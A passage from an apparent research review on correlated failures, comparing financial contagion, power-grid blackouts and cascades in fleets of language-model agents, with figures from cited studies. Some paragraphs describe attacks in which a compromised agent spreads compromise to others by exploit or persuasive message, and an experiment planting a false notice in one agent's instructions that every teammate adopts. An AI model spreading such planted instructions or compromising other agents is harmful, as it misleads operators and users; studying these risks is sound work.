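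That ranking agrees with the small contagion effects in most of the simulations that Upper reviewed. But *How interbank lending amplifies overlapping portfolio contagion* (2013), also about Austria, found that lending between banks can amplify stress from common assets even if the lending alone would not set off a large cascade.

In the A-B-C example, A's outside assets fell from 110 to 60, about 45%. Suppose B's outside assets are in the same investments and fall by the same percentage, from 45 to 24.5. B also receives only 60 from A, so it has 84.5 to pay a debt of 100 and fails. Either loss alone would have left B solvent, with equity of 5 after A's default or 24.5 after the price fall.

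### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with computer models suffered unprecedented losses. Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others so that moves in the whole market would hardly affect them. They lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, while other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. The following week, the press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. By then prices had partly recovered, with a large rebound on 10 August.

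Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same general type. The strategy buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best-performing ones, and it also lost money that week. They argue that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on unrelated credit investments, and that this moved prices against the funds with the most similar portfolios. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses and made them miss part of the rebound.

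If this is right, the losses spread without any fund defaulting on a debt to another. Each fund typically held several hundred positions, but this gave little protection because other funds held similar ones. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and based on indirect evidence. Their later paper (2011), also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, added that market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, also contributed by temporarily withdrawing capital from 8 August. A complete list of the funds' holdings might therefore have shown which funds were at risk, but not how far prices would move.

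### Language models that make the same mistakes

For AI agents, the shared component may be the language model. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A monoculture can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, independently. Both reject her 4% of the time. If they switch to a shared algorithm that wrongly rejects her only 10% of the time, each employer makes better decisions, but both now reject her 10% of the time.

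Using different language models only partly solves this, because they make many of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 160 of which all 37 got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each of those questions, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share varied fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, which suggests an average of about 60%.

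*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models in three datasets of 349, 71 and 20 models. Pairs often agreed when both were wrong, and more accurate models did so more often. Unsurprisingly, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of such questions.

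Newer models still seem to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right only 80% of the time, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. The vote's lower score than the best model is weaker evidence of correlation than the 87% figure, because less accurate voters could also cause it.

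These measurements probably don't translate directly into the chance that agents fail together. If a test's answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as making the same error. This could account for some of the extra agreement among accurate models. Agents also do more than choose answers from a list, and they can sometimes check their work.

Some evidence suggests that models share reactions as well as gaps in knowledge. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee that used red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual convention. The prompt still stated the correct probabilities in full, but about a quarter of the agents' decisions became plain errors, such as buying on bad news. If many trading agents share this reaction, one badly designed display could lead them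 all to trade in the same direction.

### A loss that does not shrink with fleet size

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, also worked out what a shared fault does to a fleet as it grows. In their model the loss of agent k is

L_k = a_k·J + ξ_k.

J is a shock common to the whole fleet, equal to M with probability p and zero otherwise. Agent k's exposure to the shock is a_k, which averages 1 across a large fleet. The last term, ξ_k, is the agent's own loss, which is independent of other agents' own losses and has mean μ.

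They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. Call this fraction t. As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out, and if t is at least p, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M·p/t + μ.

Fleet size does not appear in the formula. If M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and t is 5%, the shortfall settles at 0.75, while the average loss is 0.18. The shock occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of outcomes, however many agents there are.

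The 1,000-agent example behaves the same way. If failures are independent, an average of 1.9% of agents fail on the worst 1% of days, compared with 1.1% in a fleet of 100,000. With the shared fault, about half the fleet fails on those days at either size.

The theorem shows what follows from a shared shock, but it doesn't show that real fleets face one. Its numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee consider calibration largely unsolved. Even so, the theorem rules out assuming that a larger fleet is safer without first checking what its members share.

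They then let the agents defer to one another, so that each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average loss to its own. This multiplies both the average loss and the floor by 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.6, the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875. Without a common shock, deference raises the average loss but does not make the losses of a very large fleet any less predictable.

That changes if agents defer more under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and none is exposed to the shock J, but λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average loss in a large fleet is 0.167 in calm conditions and 0.375 under stress. The worst 5% of outcomes average 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall, and adding agents doesn't narrow this gap of 0.119. Dividing the fleet into groups that don't influence one another reduces the gap to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011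 with 64, but only if stress strikes each group independently, which would not be the case in a market-wide panic.

Arguably, these agents do share an exposure, since the same stress makes them all more deferential at once. The result still matters, because replacing the agents' models would not remove it. But it relies on the assumption that AI agents defer more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture that no experiment has tested. The response is also linear, which rules out tipping points like those in Watts's model.

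### Suppliers as nodes

A network model can include common exposures if it treats the shared components as nodes, as Caccioli and colleagues did with assets. A network of AI agents would have two layers, one for the agents and one for the language models, cloud providers, tools and data sources they use. A fault in a language model would then spread in one step to every agent that uses it. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that firms keep a register of these dependencies, which would supply the data for such a network.

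The map can include only known dependencies. It would show no connection between the two models that agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors. An operator could add a link wherever tests find correlated errors, but the tests might not include the situation that later causes a failure.

Counting failures doesn't reveal the missing links. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a shared fault, contagion and agents' responses to one another can all produce the same totals. An operator could learn more by changing which agents can contact each other and checking whether they still fail together.

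Links to suppliers can also change during a failure. Suppose two providers serve 500 agents each, and either can handle 700. If one provider fails and links are fixed, 500 agents keep working. If the 500 agents who lost their provider all switch to the other one at once, it becomes overloaded and stops too. The two-layer map would predict the first failure but miss the second unless it included capacity and switching. The model of overlapping portfolios has a similar limit, because its banks sell only after they fail.

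### When diversity helps

Suppose the operator of the 1,000 agents divides them equally among several models. Each model has a 0.5% chance per day of a fault that stops all its agents, and the faults are independent.

| Number of models | At least one group stops | All 1,000 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.0025% |
| 10 | 4.9% | practically never |

Diversity makes a total failure much rarer but a partial failure more common. In every row, an average of five agents stop each day. Diversity is worthwhile if losing all the agents at once is much worse than losing the same number over many days, as it would be for a hospital or a payment system.

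The effect of using different models also depends on how the agents work together. If any one of ten agents can do a job, running each on a different model makes the job very reliable. If the job has to pass through all ten, a fault in any model stops it, so the risk rises from 0.5% with one shared model to 4.9% with ten different ones. Adding models also raises the risk to the whole fleet if a failure in one group spreads to the others through their links, because a fault in any model can then reach every agent.

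Correlated faults reduce the benefit of using a second model. If the second model fails in half of the cases where the first one fails, all 1,000 agents stop with probability 0.25%. This is half the risk with a single model, but 100 times the risk with two independent ones.

Diversity within each agent is different from diversity between agents. A bank that spreads its money over more assets reduces its own risk but may become more like other banks. Similarly, an agent that consults five language models depends less on any one of them, but if every agent consults the same five, the agents will all tend to make the mistakes those models share.

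Using a variety of models may also protect against some attacks better than others. Nagaraj and Lee note that a technical exploit written for one system often fails on another, while a misleading message might persuade many different models. In one of their examples, a compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical links, so the attack dies out. If it also persuades an average of 0.4 others by message, and those agents spread the attack by both routes, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. More varied models could bring the total back below 1 because the exploit would work on fewer of them. But if each compromised agent persuaded an average of more than one other by message alone, variety would stop the outbreak only if it also made the agents harder to persuade.

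## Theory and data: whether adaptive populations drift towards the edge of collapse

In the models so far, someone sets or measures how many new failures each failure causes. A population could also change this number unintentionally. Operators who have seen few failures may add load or relax their safeguards, and after a large failure they may do the opposite. If these adjustments balance at the point where each failure causes about one more, the population stays at the edge of collapse. This would be an example of what physicists call self-organized criticality, in which a system's own dynamics bring it to the point where small disturbances can set off cascades of any size.

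### The sandpile

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced the idea of self-organized criticality in 1987 with a model sandpile. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which grains land at random places. Wherever the pile exceeds a threshold, some grains topple downhill and may make others topple. Sand leaves only at the edge. A shallow pile has few avalanches, so it grows steeper, while a steep pile loses sand faster than it gains it. The pile therefore settles near the slope at which losses balance arrivals. Sand builds up slowly but is released quickly, in avalanches that have no typical size.

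A simpler model shows why sizes vary so much at that point. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) approximates a cascade as a branching process, in which each failure causes a random number of new failures, λ on average. λ plays the same role as R₀. The table assumes a very large system and a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent rare events.

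| λ | Average cascade from one failure | Chance of 100 failures or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 | no finite average | 8% |

At λ = 1, the chance that a cascade exceeds x failures is about 0.8/√x, so cascades ten times as large are only about three times as rare. This is a power law, which has the general form

P(size > x) ≈ C·x^(−α).

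Here α is 0.5. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large events.

### A rule that adds links to quiet nodes

Bornholdt and Rohlf (2000), in *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks*, found a similar drift in an adaptive network. Each node is in state +1 or −1. At every update it adds up the states of the nodes that feed into it, some of which count with their sign reversed, and takes the sign of the total. The links then change as follows:

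1. Start from random states and run the network until its pattern of states repeats, or for at most 1,000 updates.
2. Pick one node at random. If its state stayed the same throughout the repeating pattern, give it a new input from a random node. If its state changed, remove one of its inputs.
3. Reverse the sign of one random link and start again.

Networks of 1,024 nodes settled at an average of about 2.55 inputs per node, whether they began with 1.5 or 3.0. Larger networks settled closer to 2, the critical value for an infinitely large network. Below that value almost every node ends up frozen in one state, and above it activity is chaotic.

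This result follows from the rule, which adds a link when the chosen node is frozen and removes one when it is active. The average number of links per node therefore stops drifting only when half the nodes are frozen. In a very large random network, the frozen share drops from nearly all to nearly none at two inputs per node, so the average can settle only there. No node needs access to the state of the whole network because, as *Modeling complex systems with adaptive networks* (2013) explains, each node's own activity carries that information. The paper argues that such self-organization should occur under fairly general conditions. Bornholdt and Rohlf tried several variants of the rule and got the same basic behaviour.

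But the rule has to push from both sides to hold a network at its critical point. In the 2006 epidemic model of Gross and colleagues, links also respond to the nodes, but neither the transmission rate nor the average degree rises when the infection disappears, so nothing moves the network back towards its threshold. Adaptation alone therefore doesn't imply self-organized criticality. The critical point in Bornholdt and Rohlf's model also doesn't separate safety from collapse, because a chaotic node is changing state, not failing. A scheduler that gives idle AI agents more inputs and busy ones fewer would follow a similar rule, but might have no effect on how far errors spread.

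A node gains or loses an input only after a complete run, so the links are fixed while activity spreads. A static model could therefore describe every run correctly and still fail to predict how connected the network will be a year later. Firms in the supply networks of Elliott, Golub and Leduc also end up at an edge, but through strategic investment.

### Learning that uses up its own information

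Patzelt and Pawelzik proposed a different route to instability, which needs no slow loading. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains it with a stick balanced on a fingertip. Any tilt grows, and the person, who reacts with a short delay, must estimate its growth rate to correct it. The estimate is the speed of the tilt divided by its angle. If the person can judge the speed only to within 0.1 degrees per second, the estimated growth rate is off by up to 0.02 per second at an angle of 5 degrees, but by up to 1 per second at 0.1 degrees. Good control thus removes the information it depends on. The stick stays almost upright for a while, then an error causes a large swing, which provides enough information to restore control.

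*Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2012) applied this to a simple simulated market. Trading strategies gain influence when they succeed, so traders exploit predictable price changes until these disappear. The remaining price changes are mostly unpredictable, and the market becomes far more sensitive to noise as it approaches perfect balance. The instability arises when the information traders absorb comes mainly from their own trading. A market that responds mostly to outside news might not behave this way.

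A similar problem could affect a monitor for AI agents if its operator retrains it only on the agents' recent failures. The better the monitor works, the fewer failures it has to learn from. This is an analogy, not a result from the market model. The operator could avoid the problem by keeping old failures in the training data.

### Blackouts as a test case

Power grids offer the most detailed evidence on self-organized criticality in a system that people run. Dobson and colleagues argue that two slow forces act on a grid: demand growth of about 2% a year, which reduces spare capacity, and engineers' upgrades to the lines involved in each blackout. Blackouts and the upgrades that follow are rare while spare capacity is ample, so demand catches up, and both become more frequent as the grid comes under strain. Because each cascade ends within a day, Dobson and colleagues treat the grid as fixed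 during a cascade.

The OPA simulation includes both forces. In it, average line loading settled at about 70% of capacity, and blackout sizes followed a power law over part of their range, much like those in the North American data. The simulation shows that these forces could bring a grid to a critical point, but not that they have done so in real grids.

The real data come from a public list of major North American blackouts. In 2004, Carreras and colleagues analysed 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998. The sizes had a heavy tail, even without the roughly half of blackouts that weather had triggered. After rescaling, their distribution closely matched that of avalanches in a simulated sandpile. The sizes also seemed to have a long memory, as one would expect if past blackouts shaped the present grid. The usual measure of memory is the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with no memory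 and higher when large values tend to follow large ones over long periods.

That second kind of evidence has weakened as the data have grown. *Initial Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2000) estimated a Hurst exponent near 0.7 from five years of records. With 15 years, the estimate fell to about 0.6. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) used 22 years and found 0.60 to 0.62 for the eastern grid but only 0.46 to 0.53 for the western one, a range that is hard to distinguish from no memory.

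Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, challenged the sandpile account using a longer version of the same list. They found that about 30% of blackouts occurred in July and August, compared with the 17% expected if blackouts were spread evenly over the year. Long gaps between blackouts were also more common than they would be if blackouts struck at random at a constant rate, as avalanches do in the sandpile. In 2016, Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps depend on when triggers such as storms occur, not on how the grid responds, and that random triggers with a slowly changing rate fit the data. This answers the objection, but it also removes one of their own arguments, because the 2004 paper had counted the timing of blackouts as evidence for self-organized criticality.

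### Heavy tails from other causes

The heavy tail is better established. In 2016, Carreras and colleagues fitted it with a method by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which uses objective criteria to choose where the tail begins and tests whether a power law fits beyond that point. Five of six fits passed the test, with α between about 0.8 and 1.2. A pass means that the data are compatible with a power law, but it doesn't rule out other heavy-tailed distributions. These values of α are higher than the 0.5 of the simplest critical cascade, although more detailed models can give other values.

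Even a perfect power law in the sizes of failures would be little evidence of what caused it. Suppose AI agents depend on many model providers, a few of which serve millions of agents and most only a handful. All providers fail equally often, and no failure spreads from one provider to another. If the number of agents per provider follows a power law, then so does the number of agents that fail at once, even though there is no cascade, critical or otherwise.

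Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, explain blackouts in a similar way. When line failures split a grid into islands, an island with too little power has to cut off customers, roughly a fixed fraction of its largest city. In their six-node example, with lines limited to 90% of their emergency capacity, the city loses 30% of its demand whether it has 100,000 people or 10 million. City sizes follow a power law, so blackout sizes do too, with a similar α. Blackout sizes lost their heavy tail in simulations where city sizes didn't have one.

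In their simulations of the German grid, between 90% and 98% of blackouts involved only one disconnection, depending on how heavily the lines were loaded, rather than a long chain of small failures. But that network, with fewer than 600 nodes, was too small to reproduce the power law. The similarity between the tails of the city-size and blackout-size distributions is also only circumstantial evidence, like the similarity between blackouts and sandpiles.

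Deliberate design can also produce heavy tails. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems that design or natural selection has optimized to perform well despite known hazards. Suppose a planner has a fixed budget for barriers that stop blackouts, and doubling the barriers in a region halves the size of a blackout there. If faults are 100 times as likely in one region as in another, the planner minimizes the average loss by giving the fault-prone region ten times as many barriers. Blackouts there are then a tenth as large as in the other region, so the rare faults cause the large blackouts. Such a system copes well with the hazards its designers expected but is very sensitive to design flaws and unexpected hazards.

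Dobson and colleagues report that Stubna and Fowler fitted the North American data with a model of this type, after assuming that blackouts spread along a line. The fit improved when they allowed some resources to be misplaced. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtain their power law only by assuming two others, which makes the result less surprising.

### Failures too large for the power law

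Some systems have more total collapses, which physicists call dragon kings, than a power law would predict. In *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017) modelled networks with weak and strong nodes. A single failure can spread through a cluster of weak nodes, but a strong node fails only once enough of its neighbours have failed. When the initial failure is above a critical size, the strong nodes start to fail too and the cascade spreads to nearly the whole system. An operator who studied only small cascades would not see this spread through the strong nodes.

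*Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* (Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza, 2023) links these events to the type of transition a system drifts towards. A gradual transition can produce either a power law or dragon kings, while an abrupt one produces hysteresis and dragon kings. Fast avoidance makes the epidemic threshold abrupt. If such a population also drifted towards its threshold, its failures might therefore be either small or near-total, with few in between. Power-grid models can also produce this pattern. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) examines how the distribution of blackout sizes changes with the tolerance of the lines and the rule by which overloaded ones fail.

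Preventing small failures can make large ones more common. In one OPA experiment, Dobson and colleagues stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten were overloaded. Small outages became rarer, but once the simulated grid had adjusted, large ones were more frequent than before. They compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up. An operator whose software automatically retries failed tasks may also lose the warnings that would have prompted a repair. The operator could keep the retries and preserve those warnings by logging each retry.

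The right remedy depends on which account is correct. If a grid drifts back to a critical point, extra capacity helps only until demand catches up. In the model by Nesti and colleagues, the gain lasts but is modest. Limiting lines to 70% of their emergency capacity instead of 90% would make large blackouts about 30% rarer, if the grid still split up in the same way. They suggest helping customers get through blackouts with local generation and storage, which would be useful under any of these accounts because the heavy tail makes large blackouts a major part of the total risk.

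### What a convincing test would need

In 2004, Carreras and colleagues acknowledged that there were no unequivocal criteria for deciding whether self-organized criticality governs blackouts. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) notes that most studies had examined only the distribution of blackout sizes, and adds tests of waiting times, predictability and scaling in space and time. These tests allow a fuller comparison with sandpiles and earthquakes, but they still only compare patterns.

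Stronger evidence would identify the slow loading and the restoring mechanism, and show that the system returns to the same point after being pushed away from it. Bornholdt and Rohlf's simulations pass this test, because networks that start with too few or too many links end up at the same point. The evidence must also show that this point is critical. A company that always restores its servers to 70% load has a restoring mechanism, but 70% may be far from any cascade threshold. Dobson and colleagues call it an open question how close real grids are to the balance between growth and upgrades.

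There seems to be no published test of this kind on a population of AI agents. In the nearest work, Song and Cai (2026, *World Model Science*) studied single agents on long tasks. They compared the task state implied by each agent's record with the true state, and counted each unbroken run of large errors as an avalanche. Longer tasks allowed larger avalanches, and errors clustered more than independent mistakes would. But in a simulated retail task, two other heavy-tailed distributions fitted avalanche sizes better than a pure power law, and a simple model in which errors tend to persist explained part of the clustering.

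Song and Cai's results on stress also do not show a drift towards collapse. When they added stress to a puzzle themselves, it predicted collapse almost perfectly. In about 98% of random pairs of a collapsed and a successful run, the collapsed run had been under more stress. Stress that arose naturally in the retail task predicted later errors in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, and task difficulty predicted them about as well. They conclude that the evidence does not support a sharply defined critical regime. Their experiments did not test whether agents return to a critical point after a disturbance.

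Work on many agents at once has a different limitation. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, cites a study of identical agents on a grid, each of which sees its four neighbours. Its control parameter was the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's answers are. Since the experimenters chose the temperature, such a study can locate a transition but can't show that a population moves there unaided.

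An operator could test for drift in a sandbox by estimating λ from records of which failures caused which, then halving the number of tasks that agents may delegate in one copy of the population, doubling it in another, and letting the agents and their managers adjust as usual. A return of λ to about 1 in both copies would be good evidence of self-organized criticality. If λ stayed where the operator had put it, or settled well below 1, the population would not be drifting to the edge. The test includes the managers because they may cause much of the loading, for example if they widen agents' permissions after each quiet month and tighten them after each incident.

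## Experiments: language-model agents on fixed networks

Static cascade models assume that both the network and the agents' response rules stay fixed. Experimenters can test the second assumption separately by placing language-model agents on a network with fixed links and recording how they respond to one another. A static model that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work when agents also change partners.

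### Measuring one agent's response

Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents on a social network, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They prompted each agent to act as a social media user trying to maximize engagement. They showed the agent a post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post, then asked whether it would share the post. The four posts were short political statements. Two called for limiting or stopping migration, one for defunding the police, and one for a right to own guns.

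Each cascade began with a randomly chosen group of agents that had already shared the post. In every round, if the number of an agent's contacts that had shared the post had risen, the program asked that agent whether to share it. An agent that declined could reconsider when more of its contacts shared, but it could not undo a share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

Since each query contained only the post and two numbers, a single response function describes how the agent behaves:

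f(m, k) = probability that an agent shares when asked once, given that m of its k contacts have shared.

Baumann and Starnini gave the model each prompt 200 times and counted the yes answers. They did this for every possible m at 147 values of k, the number of contacts, which went up to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

In Watts's model, 2 sharers among 10 contacts have the same effect as 20 among 100. The language-model agents responded very differently to these two situations. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, they shared at most 1% of the time. With 20 among 100, they shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. They didn't follow a fixed number of sharers either:

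| Contacts | Share of contacts needed for an even chance of sharing | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12 to 18 |

People may behave differently. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that Skype users' thresholds, measured as fractions, do not depend on how many contacts they have, and that well-connected Twitter users are less likely to share any given message because they split their attention among more messages.

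A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun post, but at most 23% of the time for each of the other posts.

### From single answers to cascades

An agent may face the same question several times as more of its contacts share. If each answer is independent of the earlier ones, the probability that the agent has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

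F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact shares, 20% after two and 30% after three. After the third exposure, the probability that it has shared is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

Under this formula, each agent behaves as if it had drawn a hidden threshold before the cascade began and shared once enough of its contacts had shared. The population is therefore a version of Watts's older model in which thresholds vary between agents and depend on degree.

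Baumann and Starnini put F into Gleeson and Cahalane's theory of cascades on random networks and compared the theory's predictions with full simulations in which the language model made every decision. The table shows the fraction of agents that must share a post initially for a cascade to reach half the agents. In the first two rows, the ranges cover all four posts.

| Network | Language-model agents | Prediction |
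|---|---|---|
| Random, about 5 contacts per agent | 5.9% to 20.6% | 5.8% to 21.1% |
| Uneven, with a few large hubs | 5.6% to 14.7% | 4.4% to 13.3% |
| Random, about 2 contacts per agent, gun post only | about 3% | 1.6% |

The predictions are close in absolute terms, although the last one is too low by nearly half. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences near the tipping points to the small size of the networks, which makes the jump less sharp.

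They also say that the agreement was to be expected, because for agents without memory the theory replaced each query with a random draw from the same probabilities. The experiment is therefore a better test of the method than of AI agents in general. But the method is useful because, once someone has measured the response, it predicts cascades on other networks with the same range of degrees without further queries.

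### Why an average response misleads

An operator who has not measured how agents respond at every degree might use one average response for all of them. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging the measured curves over all the degrees in the network and applying the result to every agent. On the uneven network, the average error in the predicted final size was 17% to 38% of the population, depending on the post, across initial shares from 0.5% to 30%.

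Much of this error arises because the average counts each degree once, however many agents have it. Only 11% of agents on the uneven network have ten or more contacts, but their degrees make up 94% of the average. The average therefore resembles the response of a hub, which needs a smaller fraction of its contacts to be sharing than a typical agent does. Giving more weight to common degrees, or to those that a cascade reaches more often, reduces the error on this network to between about 0.04 and 0.15.

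Predictions based on the average can also miss a large cascade. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the average gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45% chance of sharing, but the measured figure was 82%. The language-model agents produced a large cascade, and the prediction underestimated its final size by up to half the population.

Errors are largest near the tipping point because of feedback. Suppose the average response wrongly adds one sharer, and each additional sharer leads to G more on average. The total error is then 1/(1 − G) sharers, the same formula as for the average cascade size in the branching model of blackouts. G reaches 1 at the tipping point, so a tiny error in the response can have a very large effect near it.

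On networks where the cascade size jumps, an error in the tipping point also makes the predicted cascade size wrong for every initial share between the true and predicted tipping points. For the post about limiting migration on the uneven network, the predicted tipping point is 6.1% with the full response and 1% or less with the simple average. If 3% of agents share the post at the start, the simple average predicts that nearly everyone will share it, but the full response predicts a small cascade.

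Baumann and Starnini found no general way to correct for this using the structure of the network. On the same networks, errors differed by a factor of about two between posts whose responses depended about equally on degree. The error depends on which combinations of m and k the cascade reaches, and correcting it requires measuring the response at those combinations.

### Agents with a short memory

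A response function can include memory if the memory is short. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied the naming game, in which two agents each choose one of two words and succeed if their choices match. Each agent remembers its own word and its partner's from its last five interactions, which allows 1,365 different memories, counting the shorter ones at the start of a game.

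Flint and colleagues had earlier measured how likely each of four language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) was to choose each word for every possible memory. Passaro and colleagues used these probabilities instead of querying the models again, which let them simulate up to 100,000 agents. This approach becomes impractical as memory grows, because each additional interaction multiplies the number of possible memories by about four, reaching about 1.5 trillion for 20 interactions.

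The experiments tested 11 pairs of words on several networks. With three of the models, agents agreed on a word fastest when any agent could meet any other, and slowest when each had only four fixed partners, a difference of up to twelvefold. Llama agents did not follow this pattern.

The network rarely changed which word won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any two agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in every run with 5,000 or more agents, but when each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won every run with 100,000 agents.

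For one pair of words, "young" and "old", whether Llama agents reached agreement depended on whether they kept the same partners. In populations of 1,000 or more where everyone could meet, they never settled on either word. With four fixed partners each, they agreed in every run. Passaro and colleagues then kept the number of partners at four but reshuffled them before every interaction (the annealed limit), and none of the 300 runs at each population size reached agreement.

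Those last two tests differed only in whether partnerships persisted, so persistence must explain the result. An agent that keeps meeting the same four partners can probably settle on a word with them, and that local agreement can spread. If its partners keep changing, it encounters the same mixture of words as every other agent.

However, the effect was not general. For "more" and "less", agents with fixed partners reached agreement in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with larger populations. In the 42 combinations that always reached agreement, reshuffling partners usually sped it up, by a median of 14%. A static network model could therefore predict the right winner but the wrong speed for one pair of words, and the wrong outcome for another.

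### How many stubborn agents it takes

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established word. These agents always use the other word. The critical minority is the smallest share of committed agents that succeeds in at least half of 200 runs. In the most uneven network, with 10,000 agents, this share depended strongly on where the committed agents were.

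| Position of committed agents | Median critical minority | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 9% |
| Random positions | 16% | 21% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 37% |

Committed agents in well-connected positions were at least as effective as randomly placed ones in every condition, and those in poorly connected positions were never more effective than those placed at random. The ranking of positions is therefore more reliable than the size of the critical minority, which varied widely between models and words. With random placement on this network, the typical critical minority was 0.1% when Llama agents started with their less preferred word and 37% when QwQ agents started with their preferred word.

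Comparisons between whole networks were less consistent. Among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents, a randomly placed minority could be smaller and still overturn a word when each agent had four fixed partners than when everyone could meet. For the words that Llama agents preferred, the minority had to be larger with four fixed partners (a median of 31%) than when everyone could meet (24%).

Passaro and colleagues did not repeat these tests with reshuffled partners, so it is unclear whether the hubs' influence depends on lasting partnerships. It may come mostly from how often hubs interact. In the tests without committed agents, hubs reached a high rate of successful interactions slightly before other agents, and this lead was about the same with reshuffled partners.

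The simulations also assume that an agent's choice does not depend on how many partners it has. Baumann and Starnini question this assumption because their agents responded differently depending on how many they had. The assumption is reasonable in the naming game, where an agent sees one partner at a time and does not know how many it has. But an agent that knows it is a hub might behave differently.

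### Errors in small teams

Other experiments use a few agents that work together on a task. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of three or four agents in six common software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in teams with a reviewer. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents had.

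The infection rate again depended on where the error started. In two of the frameworks, workers communicate with one another only through a manager. When the error started with the manager, the infection rate was 100% in both. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9% in one and 9.7% in the other. The manager passes its own errors directly to the workers, but it can stop one worker's error from reaching the rest.

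Xie and colleagues also fitted an epidemic-type model to teams of five agents that passed on a meaningless codeword. The model has a transmission probability β for each link and a correction rate δ. It matched the observed curves well, but this is a weak test because they fitted two parameters to four points on each curve. The fitted β ranged from 0.37 when every agent could read every other agent's messages to 0.92 in a one-way chain, so a value measured on one network might be misleading on another.

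The threshold formula used by Xie and colleagues can be wrong for small teams. It predicts that an error will grow if β times the largest eigenvalue of the network's link matrix exceeds δ. In a one-way chain, this eigenvalue is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent, so the formula predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain. The eigenvalue describes whether an error can keep multiplying over many rounds, but an error can reach every agent in a short chain in a single pass. Xie and colleagues describe their risk index as a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

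In July 2026, Niu and colleagues tested their model of false claims on six agents running on Grok 4.3. They used 36 fictional tasks, each with two possible answers, and gave each agent two, four or five contacts. The average number of contacts that directly adopted the first agent's error was 0.667 with two contacts, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five. This looks like evidence that more links make errors spread further.

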